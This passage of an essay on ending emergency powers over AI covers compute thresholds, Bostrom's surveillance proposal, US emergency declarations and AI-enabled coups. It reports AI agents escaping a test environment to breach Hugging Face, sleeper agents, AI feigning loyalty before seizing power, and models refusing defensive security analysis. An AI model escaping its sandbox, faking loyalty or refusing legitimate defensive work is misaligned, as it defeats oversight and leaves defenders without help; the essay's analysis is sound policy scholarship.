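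The main objection to this view is that a sharp line between normal and exceptional times is useful, even if it is philosophically crude. If officials may weigh safety against liberty at any time, they can nearly always conclude that safety matters more. A sharp line at least forces them to announce that they are crossing it. This is a serious objection, but the line protects people only if someone can make officials step back over it. Mittiga cites Lazar's argument that emergency powers can be legally limited and still fully compatible with authoritarian rule. Lazar puts more weight on whether other people can hold those in power to account, through informal pressure as well as law.

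### Length, accountability and false description

These writers disagree partly because they object to different things. On the restoration argument, a permanent emergency power is wrong because it lasts. Lazar sees a greater danger in a leader who does not have to answer to anyone. Walzer insists most strongly that people should not give a bad arrangement a comforting name.

How long an emergency power lasts is, on its own, a poor guide to whether it is legitimate. Police who secretly hold a man for two days may wrong him badly, while a power to isolate infectious patients can remain law for a century without troubling anyone. Length matters when the same people bear the burden year after year, or when the reason for the power has weakened.

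Tunisia shows why accountability matters, because its state of emergency became more dangerous after July 2021 even though the decree behind it had not changed. Critics of the American president's authority to launch nuclear weapons likewise object that one person can use it alone, not that anyone has falsely promised it will lapse.

Misdescription is a separate wrong, and the one most closely tied to threats with no defined end. Nona Mamulashvili, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, describes it in surveillance, where governments postpone privacy until the threat wanes rather than abolish it. When they define the threat as continuous, the postponement becomes permanent, even though the people affected agreed only to a delay.

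A temporary power can become permanent without anyone lying. A minister may sincerely expect the danger to pass within three years. But that expectation becomes harder to believe with each renewal, and eventually a government that still calls the power temporary is either not paying attention or being dishonest.

A government that has falsely described a power as temporary can correct this fairly easily by saying that it will hold the power until the legislature takes it away, as France roughly did in 2017. But describing a power honestly does not make it acceptable, since a dictator can truthfully announce that he intends to rule for life. The lack of accountability is therefore the more serious wrong. The two are connected, though, because voters cannot properly judge a power they believe is about to end. The French government now at least has to defend its powers as permanent restrictions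 on people whom no court has convicted, which is harder than defending them as it did on the night of the Paris attacks.

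## Is there a point at which the danger from AI will have passed?

A government that took emergency powers over artificial intelligence could honestly call them temporary only if it had reason to expect the danger to pass. Whether it did would depend on which danger it meant. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four: people lose control of AI systems, somebody uses AI to cause mass harm, great powers go to war over AI, or a regime uses AI to stay in power permanently. Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that thinks present trends will probably end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The list is useful even to readers who find that forecast too gloomy, because an event that ended one of these dangers might leave another in place or make it worse.

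### The time of perils

Many people who think the danger is severe also think it will be brief. The time of perils hypothesis holds that the risk of human extinction is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period. It goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets inventing technologies that could destroy them. Only those prudent or lucky enough to set limits survived. The philosopher Toby Ord developed the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, at one in six by 2100. He thinks humanity can grow out of the danger by acquiring virtues such as patience and prudence.

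If the hypothesis is true, emergency powers could be temporary, lasting only until the risk fell. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that nobody has given a good enough reason to expect such a fall. He is arguing against the claim that reducing the risk of extinction is astronomically valuable, but his calculation also shows how much would have to be true for the hypothesis to hold.

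Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in each century of a perilous period that lasts *N* centuries. Then:

P(reaching safety) = 0.8ᴺ

At a 20% risk per century, humanity's chance of surviving the dangerous period is 64% if it lasts two centuries, 11% if it lasts ten, and about one in 70,000 if it lasts fifty. With two dangerous centuries, Thorstad values cutting this century's risk by a tenth at 16 centuries of human life if the later risk is 0.1% per century, but at only 1.6 if the later risk is 1%. The cut is as valuable as its supporters claim only if the dangerous period is short and the risk then falls at least two-hundredfold and stays there.

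Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the danger to pass. The first is that humanity will become wiser, for example by uniting. But some countries already contain at least a twentieth of the world's population, so a world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect. It might then take extinction twenty times as seriously, which is far too little. The second is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they have on pollution. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model of this, but it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the feared risks come from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it. The third is that people will settle other planets, which would help against asteroids but probably not against a hostile AI that had already taken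 control of Earth.

An emergency could end on easier terms than these. Governments already live with the risk of nuclear war under ordinary law, and that risk is surely well above 0.1% per century. Before a government can give up emergency powers over AI, the risk must fall far enough for ordinary law to handle, and stay low long enough that the government does not need the powers back the following year. Thorstad's doubts still apply to the second requirement, because if new technology created the danger, it is natural to expect more powerful technology to increase it.

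Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the danger from AI has passed, too. At a risk of 20% per century, fifty such years would be likely even if the danger had not changed. A government would instead have to identify whatever was supposed to make AI safer and check that it had happened.

### Five candidate end points

| End point | Evidence that it had arrived | Who could check | What could undo it |
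|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable method for making advanced AI safe | Outside teams can predict and control new systems, including ones built to deceive them | Independent evaluators with full access | A new design, or a developer who skips the method |
| A halt in capability growth | Years without progress on hard tasks, despite heavy investment | Anyone who can test the models | A new idea |
| Defences that outpace attacks | Attacks fail more often as AI improves | Regulators and security teams, one field at a time | A new kind of attack |
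| A stable international regime | Inspectors can account for chips and large training runs, even during a crisis between members | International inspectors | A withdrawal, or a cheaper way to train AI |
| A safe superintelligence that prevents dangerous rivals | No dangerous rival appears | Mainly whoever controls it | Perhaps nothing |

Barnett and Scher want governments to build the ability to halt work on the most advanced AI, and to keep a halt in place until the field has "justified confidence" that it can continue without catastrophe. They think this could take decades. This is the closest their plan comes to an end condition, but someone would still have to decide whose confidence counts and what justifies it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that there is no agreed measure of either AI's capabilities or society's means of controlling them.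 Tests could also mislead, because a system that behaved well only during testing would pass.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call deception an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. They also liken the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, to the risk from an asteroid. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was already bound to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. By contrast, no measurement today can show whether there will be a nuclear war in the next ten years.

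If that comparison is right, research could one day show that misalignment is not a danger, and powers based on that danger could end. But AI designs, unlike asteroids, change every few months. A result about one generation of AI would have to hold for the next, and a government might reasonably wait to see whether it did. Misuse is closer to nuclear war, because a system that reliably obeys its user will also obey a terrorist. Even a complete solution to misalignment would therefore leave misuse as grounds for emergency powers.

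AI capabilities could stop growing because researchers ran out of ideas. But AI has recovered from long periods of disappointment, known as AI winters, so a few flat years would be weak evidence that progress had ended. Existing systems would also remain available. If governments imposed a halt, it would be the emergency measure, so it could not also mark the end of the emergency. Barnett and Scher accept that such a halt is not a complete strategy. They rate the risks of lost control, misuse and war under a halt as low, but the risk of locking in a bad regime as medium.

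Better defences would spread power most widely, since each hospital or power company would protect its own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor propose measuring the balance between attack and defence in each field. This is practical for software, where people can count flaws and track how quickly defenders fix them. Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up everywhere, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. The balance is also harder to measure in biology, because nobody can safely run a realistic trial of a pandemic. A government that used this test might end an emergency over software years before it could end one over biology.

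An international regime is easier to observe, because states publicly sign a treaty and admit inspectors. But the danger would return if the regime stopped working, so its restrictions would have to be permanent. The emergency could still end if national governments gave up their exceptional powers and relied on the treaty. Much would then depend on whether inspectors could find violations, which become harder to detect as AI gets cheaper to train.

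Some people hope that a safe superintelligence, an AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains, would stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Thorstad mentions the idea in a footnote but sets it aside as too large for his paper, so his case against the time of perils does not test it. Barnett and Scher discuss a related scenario, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and uses it to take control of AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse as low, but the risks of lost control, war and a bad lock-in as high.

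Outsiders would also find it very hard to verify this end point, because an absence of rivals would look the same whether the system was protecting humanity or only its owners. The arrangement would violate Rossiter's rule that those who hold emergency powers must not decide when to end them. If the owners controlled the superintelligence, they would decide, and if nobody controlled it, no legislature or court could decide. The danger from rival systems might be over, but only because one government, company or machine had gained power that nobody else could take away.

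### Why a fixed limit reaches ever smaller actors

A halt or a treaty needs some way to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. The usual method is a compute threshold, an amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which legal duties or bans apply. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, which Lawfare noted was more than anyone had then used. A run of that size needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, so a government can find it. But researchers keep discovering ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years:

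Operations needed = 10²⁶ / *g*ᵗ

If efficiency improves threefold each year, the same model needs about 4 × 10²³ operations after five years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it needs only about 1.3 × 10²². The table shows what this means for a regulator, assuming a 100-day training run on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At the start, the run needs about 29,000 chips.

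| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Operations needed after five years | Chips needed after five years | Years until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1,500 | 17 |
| 3 times | 4 × 10²³ | 120 | 9 |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10²² | 4 | 6 |

The true rate is uncertain. Using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which shares some of the same researchers, gave higher but broadly consistent estimates. However, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the gain appears only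 in large training runs. If so, small groups are catching up more slowly than the table suggests.

A halt might also slow the improvement, because researchers need computation to discover better methods. But to be sure of this, a government would have to restrict research and publication as well as chips. Barnett and Scher list the security of "algorithmic secrets" among the problems to solve.

To keep a fixed level of capability out of reach, a government must therefore keep lowering the threshold. It might begin by supervising a few large companies, then universities and small firms, and eventually individuals. If it left the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, after five years of threefold annual improvement a developer just below the line could train a model that would originally have needed about 2.4 × 10²⁸. Nuclear inspectors have this problem much less, because a bomb still takes several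 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

In all three rows of the table, a single chip becomes enough in less than two decades. If justified confidence takes decades to reach, the controls would be at their most intrusive, and probably their least effective, while the government was still waiting for the evidence that would let it end them.

### Bostrom's permanent watch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers where such controls might lead in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No government could have removed these materials from circulation, and in any large population a few people would have used the bomb whatever the punishment. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A black ball is a technology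 that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much stronger. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

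Bostrom argues that general protection would require two things that no government now has: global governance strong enough to settle the gravest conflicts between states, and policing that can stop almost any individual or small group before they act. To show what such policing might involve, he describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear around the neck. AI software would examine the recordings as they arrive and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth this way would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

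Bostrom writes that a vulnerability closes when people find an affordable defence or lose the ability to make the weapon, and that otherwise the world becomes permanently vulnerable. But closing one vulnerability would not justify removing the surveillance, because it is also meant to deal with inventions that nobody has made yet. Even if every known danger passed, people would have reason to keep it for as long as they kept inventing things.

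Bostrom suggests that governments could build the system in advance but hardly use it, since a dangerous discovery might give them only days or hours to respond. He admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone could use the system. He also thinks that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis, which is plausible given how fast Congress passed the Patriot Act. But a system on standby is even harder to end than an emergency in force, because people would see few of its harms while it was idle, and its supporters could always say that the next black ball might appear tomorrow.

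Bostrom does not say that governments should set up surveillance or a global government. He leaves most of the arguments against them out of his paper, and says those arguments could outweigh his own. He also notes that, under his hypothesis, one dominant superpower could impose the necessary controls on everyone else. The hypothesis therefore gives a reason to concentrate power but no test for when to disperse it.

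Cheaper training does not prove that AI is a black ball, because by the time a small group can train a model that once took 10²⁶ operations, large companies and governments will have much stronger models that they can use for defence. People who want exceptional controls on AI and people who would regulate it like other technologies disagree mainly about whether these defences will be enough.

### AI as a normal technology

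Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary regulation can deal with most of the danger. Makers of steamboats, food and aircraft also once competed by neglecting safety, until regulators made unsafe companies bear the cost. The same has happened with self-driving cars, where Waymo has a strong safety record and leads the market, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument, so it does not cover one of the four dangers that Barnett and Scher describe.

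They also argue that people should not rely mainly on AI models to refuse harmful requests. A request for a persuasive email does not show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. They favor strengthening the systems that criminals attack, for example with email filters, secure browsers and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's advice to policymakers is "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

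In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor answer a critic who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify measures such as restricting what companies may release. They describe the drawbacks of extraordinary intervention and propose ways to improve resilience without it. They admit that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

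Like Britain's climate law, their approach needs no end point, because rules for aircraft do not depend on a promise that flying will one day be safe. But it works only if AI is similar enough to the older technologies. The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects would not make AI normal. It nevertheless says that their policy conclusions may be correct, because strong defences matter more when a technology is abnormal.

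### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and stole internal credentials. The company said an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). A few days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The agents had escaped their test environment. Hendrix (2026), in *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*, notes that OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks for an evaluation.

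Much of the defence was ordinary security work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced the stolen credentials, tightened access to its computers, improved its alerts and informed the police. It found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with its public models or datasets. AI also helped the company detect and reconstruct the intrusion, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected.

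They had also warned that restricting models could leave defenders without help. When Hugging Face asked leading American models to analyse the attack, the models' safety guardrails blocked the work. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the company used a Chinese model instead. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* adds that the Trump administration had made limits on hacking abilities a condition of releasing the American models. If so, a government measure meant to reduce the danger made this attack harder to investigate. More than 40 organisations then formed an alliance to share defensive tools, although Platformer regards it mostly as a lobbying effort.

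Other facts fit the normal technology view less well. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a badly behaved system would fail in low-stakes settings before anyone trusted it with important ones. But these agents were still in a test when they damaged a real company that had not agreed to take part. Mathew Ingram reports that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent a week at OpenAI and could analyse the attack only with the help of other AI agents. If investigators rely on AI to find out what another AI has done, they also need a way to check the AI they are using.

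Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames poor governance and warns against inflated claims about AI attacks. That is a fair reading of this case. Regulators could require better isolation of tests and prompt disclosure of escapes without declaring an emergency or setting an end date. But the incident is weak evidence about worse incidents, since Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and could replace what the agents stole.

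Regulators learned to make steamboats and aircraft safer largely by studying accidents. This works when enough people and institutions survive each accident to correct the mistake. They would survive most attacks on software, so ordinary regulation is a reasonable choice for those. Ordinary regulation is much less reassuring for an engineered pandemic, because the first failure could kill millions of people before anyone could learn from it.

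## How would emergency measures against AI come to an end?

The United States has had a declared national emergency partly about AI since August 2023. The emergency concerns a rival country's progress, so learning how to make AI safe would not end it.

### The emergencies already declared

On 9 August 2023, Joe Biden declared an emergency under IEEPA in Executive Order 14105. He found that "countries of concern" were following long-term strategies to advance semiconductors, quantum computing and AI for military and intelligence purposes, and that American investment could help them. The order's annex names one such country, China, along with Hong Kong and Macau. Biden told the Treasury to write rules requiring Americans to report some investments in Chinese companies working on these technologies and banning others. The Treasury can also force an investor to sell a prohibited stake.

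IEEPA covers only threats that come in whole or substantial part from abroad, so a president would probably need a different law to address a threat from an American company's AI.

Biden renewed the emergency in August 2024, according to the Federal Register, and Donald Trump renewed it in August 2025 and August 2026. In the latest Federal Register notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries*, Trump justified the renewal by citing continuing activities "such as the comprehensive, long-term strategies of countries of concern". Biden had described the threat in almost the same words three years earlier. Trump's notice does not mention whether the investment rules have slowed China down.

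This reason would hold until China stopped trying to develop technology with military uses, which no great power is likely to do. Even a serious setback for its AI companies would not make the reason false, because China's strategy would remain. The order does require the Treasury to report to the president at least once a year on how well the rules work, with any recommendations for adding or removing technologies and countries. A president could narrow or revoke the emergency in response to those reports, but the order does not specify any finding that would require him to.

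A bargain with China is a more likely way for the emergency to end. Presidents have ended several emergencies declared over particular governments in exchange for something they wanted, and Trump and Xi Jinping began talks on AI in September 2026. If the emergency ended this way, China's AI might be just as capable as before.

Ending the emergency might not end the restrictions. The investment programme began under an emergency but became ordinary law less than two and a half years later, in December 2025, when Trump signed a defence law that included the COINS Act. The act gives the programme express authority from Congress. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that the act did not immediately change the programme or its rules. According to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, the existing rules stay in effect until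 the Treasury replaces them, which it must do by 13 March 2027.

Trump had some reason to renew the emergency in 2026, because the existing rules were written under it. That reason will weaken once the new rules are in place. But the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025) is a discouraging precedent, since it renewed the 2001 export-control emergency seven years after Congress passed a permanent law.

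Another emergency that came to cover AI began before today's large models existed. In April 2015 Barack Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad. In October 2023 Biden informed Congress that he was using that emergency to require records and reports on foreigners who rent American computing power, including those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. He did not have to declare a new emergency, and instead cited the old one and "developments in associated technologies".

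This requirement was part of the same 2023 order that made developers report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order after he returned to office, as IBTimes UK's *Alisa Valdes-Rodriguez Warns Trump's AI Deregulation Could Weaken US Cybersecurity* recounts. But revoking it did not end the 2015 emergency, and while that emergency lasts, any president can extend it to AI again. Truman's 1950 proclamation was useful to later presidents for the same reason. Criminals and foreign intelligence services will probably attack computers for as long as people use them, so the cyber emergency, like Truman's, has no natural end.

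### What newer proposals would wait for

Most newer proposals are about the AI systems themselves. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Earlier that year Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

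The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, organised an open letter in March 2023 asking for a pause in training. In October 2025 it organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty soon afterwards. Some heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have also asked for limits on their own industry.

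| Measure | What it restricts | What would end the restriction | Kind of end condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The passing of at least six months | Date |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a much more capable model to develop its successors | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it | Date, for each model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: the pause | Development of advanced AI | A new federal agency with rules and a review process | Institution |
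| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | AI data centres | "Strong national safeguards" | Institution |
| Capability thresholds (Amodei and Altman) | Models beyond each threshold | Adequate safeguards | Evidence, for each threshold |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | Evidence and public support |
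| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and some research | AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks | Evidence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: the ban | Superintelligence | Nothing | None |
| Executive Order 14105 | American investment in Chinese AI and other technologies | Nothing but a president's decision | None |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time and the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make AI safer. That is an estimate of how much delay would help, not an expiry date. If two years passed with little progress on safety, his argument would support waiting longer.

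Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposed a law with a much shorter limit. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

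This would work like quarantine for ships, where the rule is permanent but each crew knows when it can go ashore. Nobody would have to decide that the danger from AI in general has passed. The weakness is that an agency could extend the wait. The American government has used repeated 90-day orders to keep a coal plant open long after it was due to close, and a regulator worried about a model might do something similar. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version of the wait, but Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that it lasts only 14 days.

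**Institutions.** The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would end when a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Anyone could see whether that had happened, and it might take only a few years. But the condition depends only on what the government has done, so the pause could end even if AI had become more dangerous. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving the agency short of staff, or end it quickly with weak rules. A permanent licensing system would then replace the pause, and companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced AI. The condition for ending the moratorium on data centres is vaguer, since people will disagree about which safeguards are strong.

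The superintelligence statement and MIRI's treaty tie the restriction most closely to the danger. But it is doubtful that anyone could verify that their conditions had been met, and the same is true of any claim that AI has become safe. The statement also requires public support, so voters could reject superintelligence even after scientists had agreed that it was safe, perhaps because they feared for their jobs. That would be a legitimate choice, but the ban would no longer rest on the danger that justified it.

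Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November 2026, as quoted by Phillips, that progress past each of a series of capability thresholds should require proof of sufficient safeguards. Amodei similarly wants an agency to set thresholds and block models that pass them without matching improvements in safety. Tests at each threshold are easier to satisfy than a single test for all future AI, because evaluators only have to judge the next step. But the controls never end, because there is always another threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would keep cautious companies from losing out to careless ones. This is a fair point, though a leading company would also want its rivals to accept such standards.

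The bill's ban on superintelligence is meant to be permanent. Its sponsors compare the maximum prison sentence of 20 years with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Many emergency powers are objectionable because they are falsely promised to be temporary, but nobody who voted for this ban would expect it to lapse. A later Congress could still repeal it, subject to the president's veto.

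The wording of the ban matters more to AI companies than the length of the temporary pause, because the ban could also make much of the pause permanent. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes the banned systems as those that exceed human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity. But Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that definition, many of the advanced systems covered by the pause might become permanently illegal before the agency finished its rules.

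### Sanders declares an emergency

On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and demanded immediate action from Congress. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, notes that this changed no law, because only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. No vote followed, and the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September.

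The speech therefore resembled the climate declarations that confer no powers. On the same day, the Trump administration urged banks, energy companies and other vital industries to strengthen their computer systems, but said that advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Blaze Media's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026). Only Trump could have given Sanders's declaration legal force, and he evidently did not agree with it.

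Hindustan Times lists the evidence Sanders gave. He cited disruptions to air travel, banking and email, though it isn't clear that AI caused them all. He also quoted the British prime minister as saying there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who estimates a 10 to 20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within a few decades.

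A government could tell whether cyberattacks had fallen back to their earlier level, but it has no comparable way to tell whether the risk that Hinton puts at 10 to 20% had fallen to 1%. An emergency based on his estimate would therefore be much harder to end.

Sanders conceded that AI might turn out well without safeguards from Congress, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (reported in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*). This is a reasonable attitude to a possible catastrophe, but it is a better argument for permanent regulation than for an emergency, because it would be just as persuasive in ten or thirty years, as long as some risk remained.

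The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, acknowledged that the speech invoked no legal powers but argued that its language could still do harm. It said that making companies seek government approval would rule out the best outcomes of AI along with the worst. It also warned that Sanders might be crying wolf, leaving people less willing to respond to a real AI emergency, such as a widespread cyberattack. It quoted the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein's remark that there was "nothing as permanent as a temporary emergency", and recommended work by its scholar Kevin Frazier on limiting the government's power in an AI emergency.

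The warning about crying wolf is plausible, but people may also ignore a danger because officials keep telling them it is not urgent. Heinlein's remark doesn't describe Sanders's bill well, since the bill openly makes the ban permanent and sets a condition for ending the pause. The remark fits Executive Order 14105 much better. Two presidents have renewed the national emergency it declared a total of three times, with far less public argument than followed a speech that had no legal effect.

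Sanders plans to reintroduce the pause and the ban in 2027, according to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so the bill should have a better chance of a hearing and perhaps a vote. But Trump has resisted broad federal oversight of AI and could veto the bill.

### Could control of AI keep an emergency going?

Every end condition depends on people who can hold the government to it. Emergency control of AI might weaken those people in a way that control of airfields or oil exports never did. If a government took over the leading AI companies, or reserved their best systems for itself, it could gain new tools for watching opponents, enforcing orders and persuading voters. This could make it harder for legislators and judges to take the emergency powers away.

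Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and other workers, who can refuse orders, strike or tell the public what they have seen. If AI systems loyal to one leader could do all these jobs, such resistance would lose most of its force. The same systems could also run surveillance and propaganda, target political opponents and search a constitution for legal weaknesses. Elaine Scarry objected that nuclear weapons let a president wage war without the cooperation of a large army. Advanced AI might also let rulers police and administer a country without the many people this has always required.

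Replacing human workers with AI would matter even if nobody planned a coup. Edward Snowden's leak helped lead Congress to limit phone-record collection in 2015. If AI systems had done his and his colleagues' jobs, the leak might not have happened.

An emergency could also speed up the change. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival country leads officials to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but give them no clear guidance for when the two conflict. Forethought advises governments not to put AI development into a single central project unless they need to in order to reduce other risks. That exception is awkward because a government would give the same reason for taking emergency control.

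Much of this argument is conjecture. Forethought says the danger depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and no government has replaced its army or civil service with machines. Experts disagree about whether and when AI will surpass the best human experts, though Forethought notes that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. There is more support for the claim that an AI could be secretly loyal to one person. Researchers have built experimental "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their goals until they can act on them, so such loyalty is at least technically conceivable.

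The events at Hugging Face cast some doubt on whether AI can be perfectly loyal. Amodei described OpenAI's agents there as a "fanatically devoted collective", but they were attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. A leader could hardly rely on systems like that. Forethought replies that a coup might still succeed for a time with AI that only appeared loyal, until the systems seized power for themselves. This answers the objection, but such a plan would make little sense for a leader who understood the risk.

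Even without superhuman AI, legislators might struggle to judge whether the emergency was over. Under emergency control, the government might be the only one able to test the most advanced systems, so it would know more than anyone else about whether they were still dangerous. Legislators voting on renewal would have to rely on what it chose to tell them, much as Congress did when it considered renewing the Patriot Act powers in 2005.

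Timing would matter a great deal if control of AI did strengthen its holder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance in the first year that a legislature or court ends the powers. In each later year, the chance is *r* times what it was the year before. The probability that nobody ever ends the powers is then:

P(never ends) = (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.2*r*) × (1 − 0.2*r*²) × …

| Change in the yearly chance of ending the powers | Value of *r* | Probability that they never end |
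|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0% |
| Falls by a tenth each year | 0.9 | 12% |
| Falls by a quarter each year | 0.75 | 43% |
| Halves each year | 0.5 | 65% |

If the yearly chance of ending the powers does not fall, somebody eventually ends them. If it halves each year, there is only a 35% chance that anyone ever ends them, and nine-tenths of that chance falls in the first three years. After five years, the chance of ending them in the next year is below 1%, so a five-year sunset clause would come too late.

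Nobody knows the real value of *r*, and it could be above 1. Legislators could use AI to check the government's claims, much as Hugging Face used it to reconstruct the attack on its systems. But they would need access to AI that is good enough for the job, and an emergency measure that reserved the best systems for the executive would make that less likely.

The danger also depends on what a government does. Restricting investment in Chinese companies gives the Treasury information about investors but no advanced AI. A pause that applied to everyone, including the armed forces, would give officials new inspection powers but no better AI than anyone else had. The agency in the Sanders and Casar bill falls in between. It would monitor the most advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence, so its staff might have access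 to systems that nobody else could lawfully keep. A pause that bound private companies but exempted the military or intelligence agencies would be the most worrying, because the government could keep improving its AI while everyone who might check its power had to stop.

Leaving control with the companies has a similar risk. Forethought counts leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. If a government took the systems away from the companies, it might prevent a coup by company leaders but make one by people in government easier. Much would depend on whether the government shared access with people able and willing to oppose it.

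## What can limit emergency power when the end date is unknown?

A legislature can limit emergency powers even when it cannot tell when the danger will pass. It can make the powers harder to keep over time, divide control of them, or narrow what they allow. Each design addresses only some of the reasons emergencies last.

### Rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution*, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed making emergency powers harder to renew over time. He expected terrorist attacks to recur for decades. Under his plan, the government could act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then keep the emergency in force for two or three months. After that, each renewal would last two months and would need 60% of the votes the first time, 70% the second and 80% from then on. In a shorter version for The American Prospect,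 Ackerman said he had no stake in the exact numbers.

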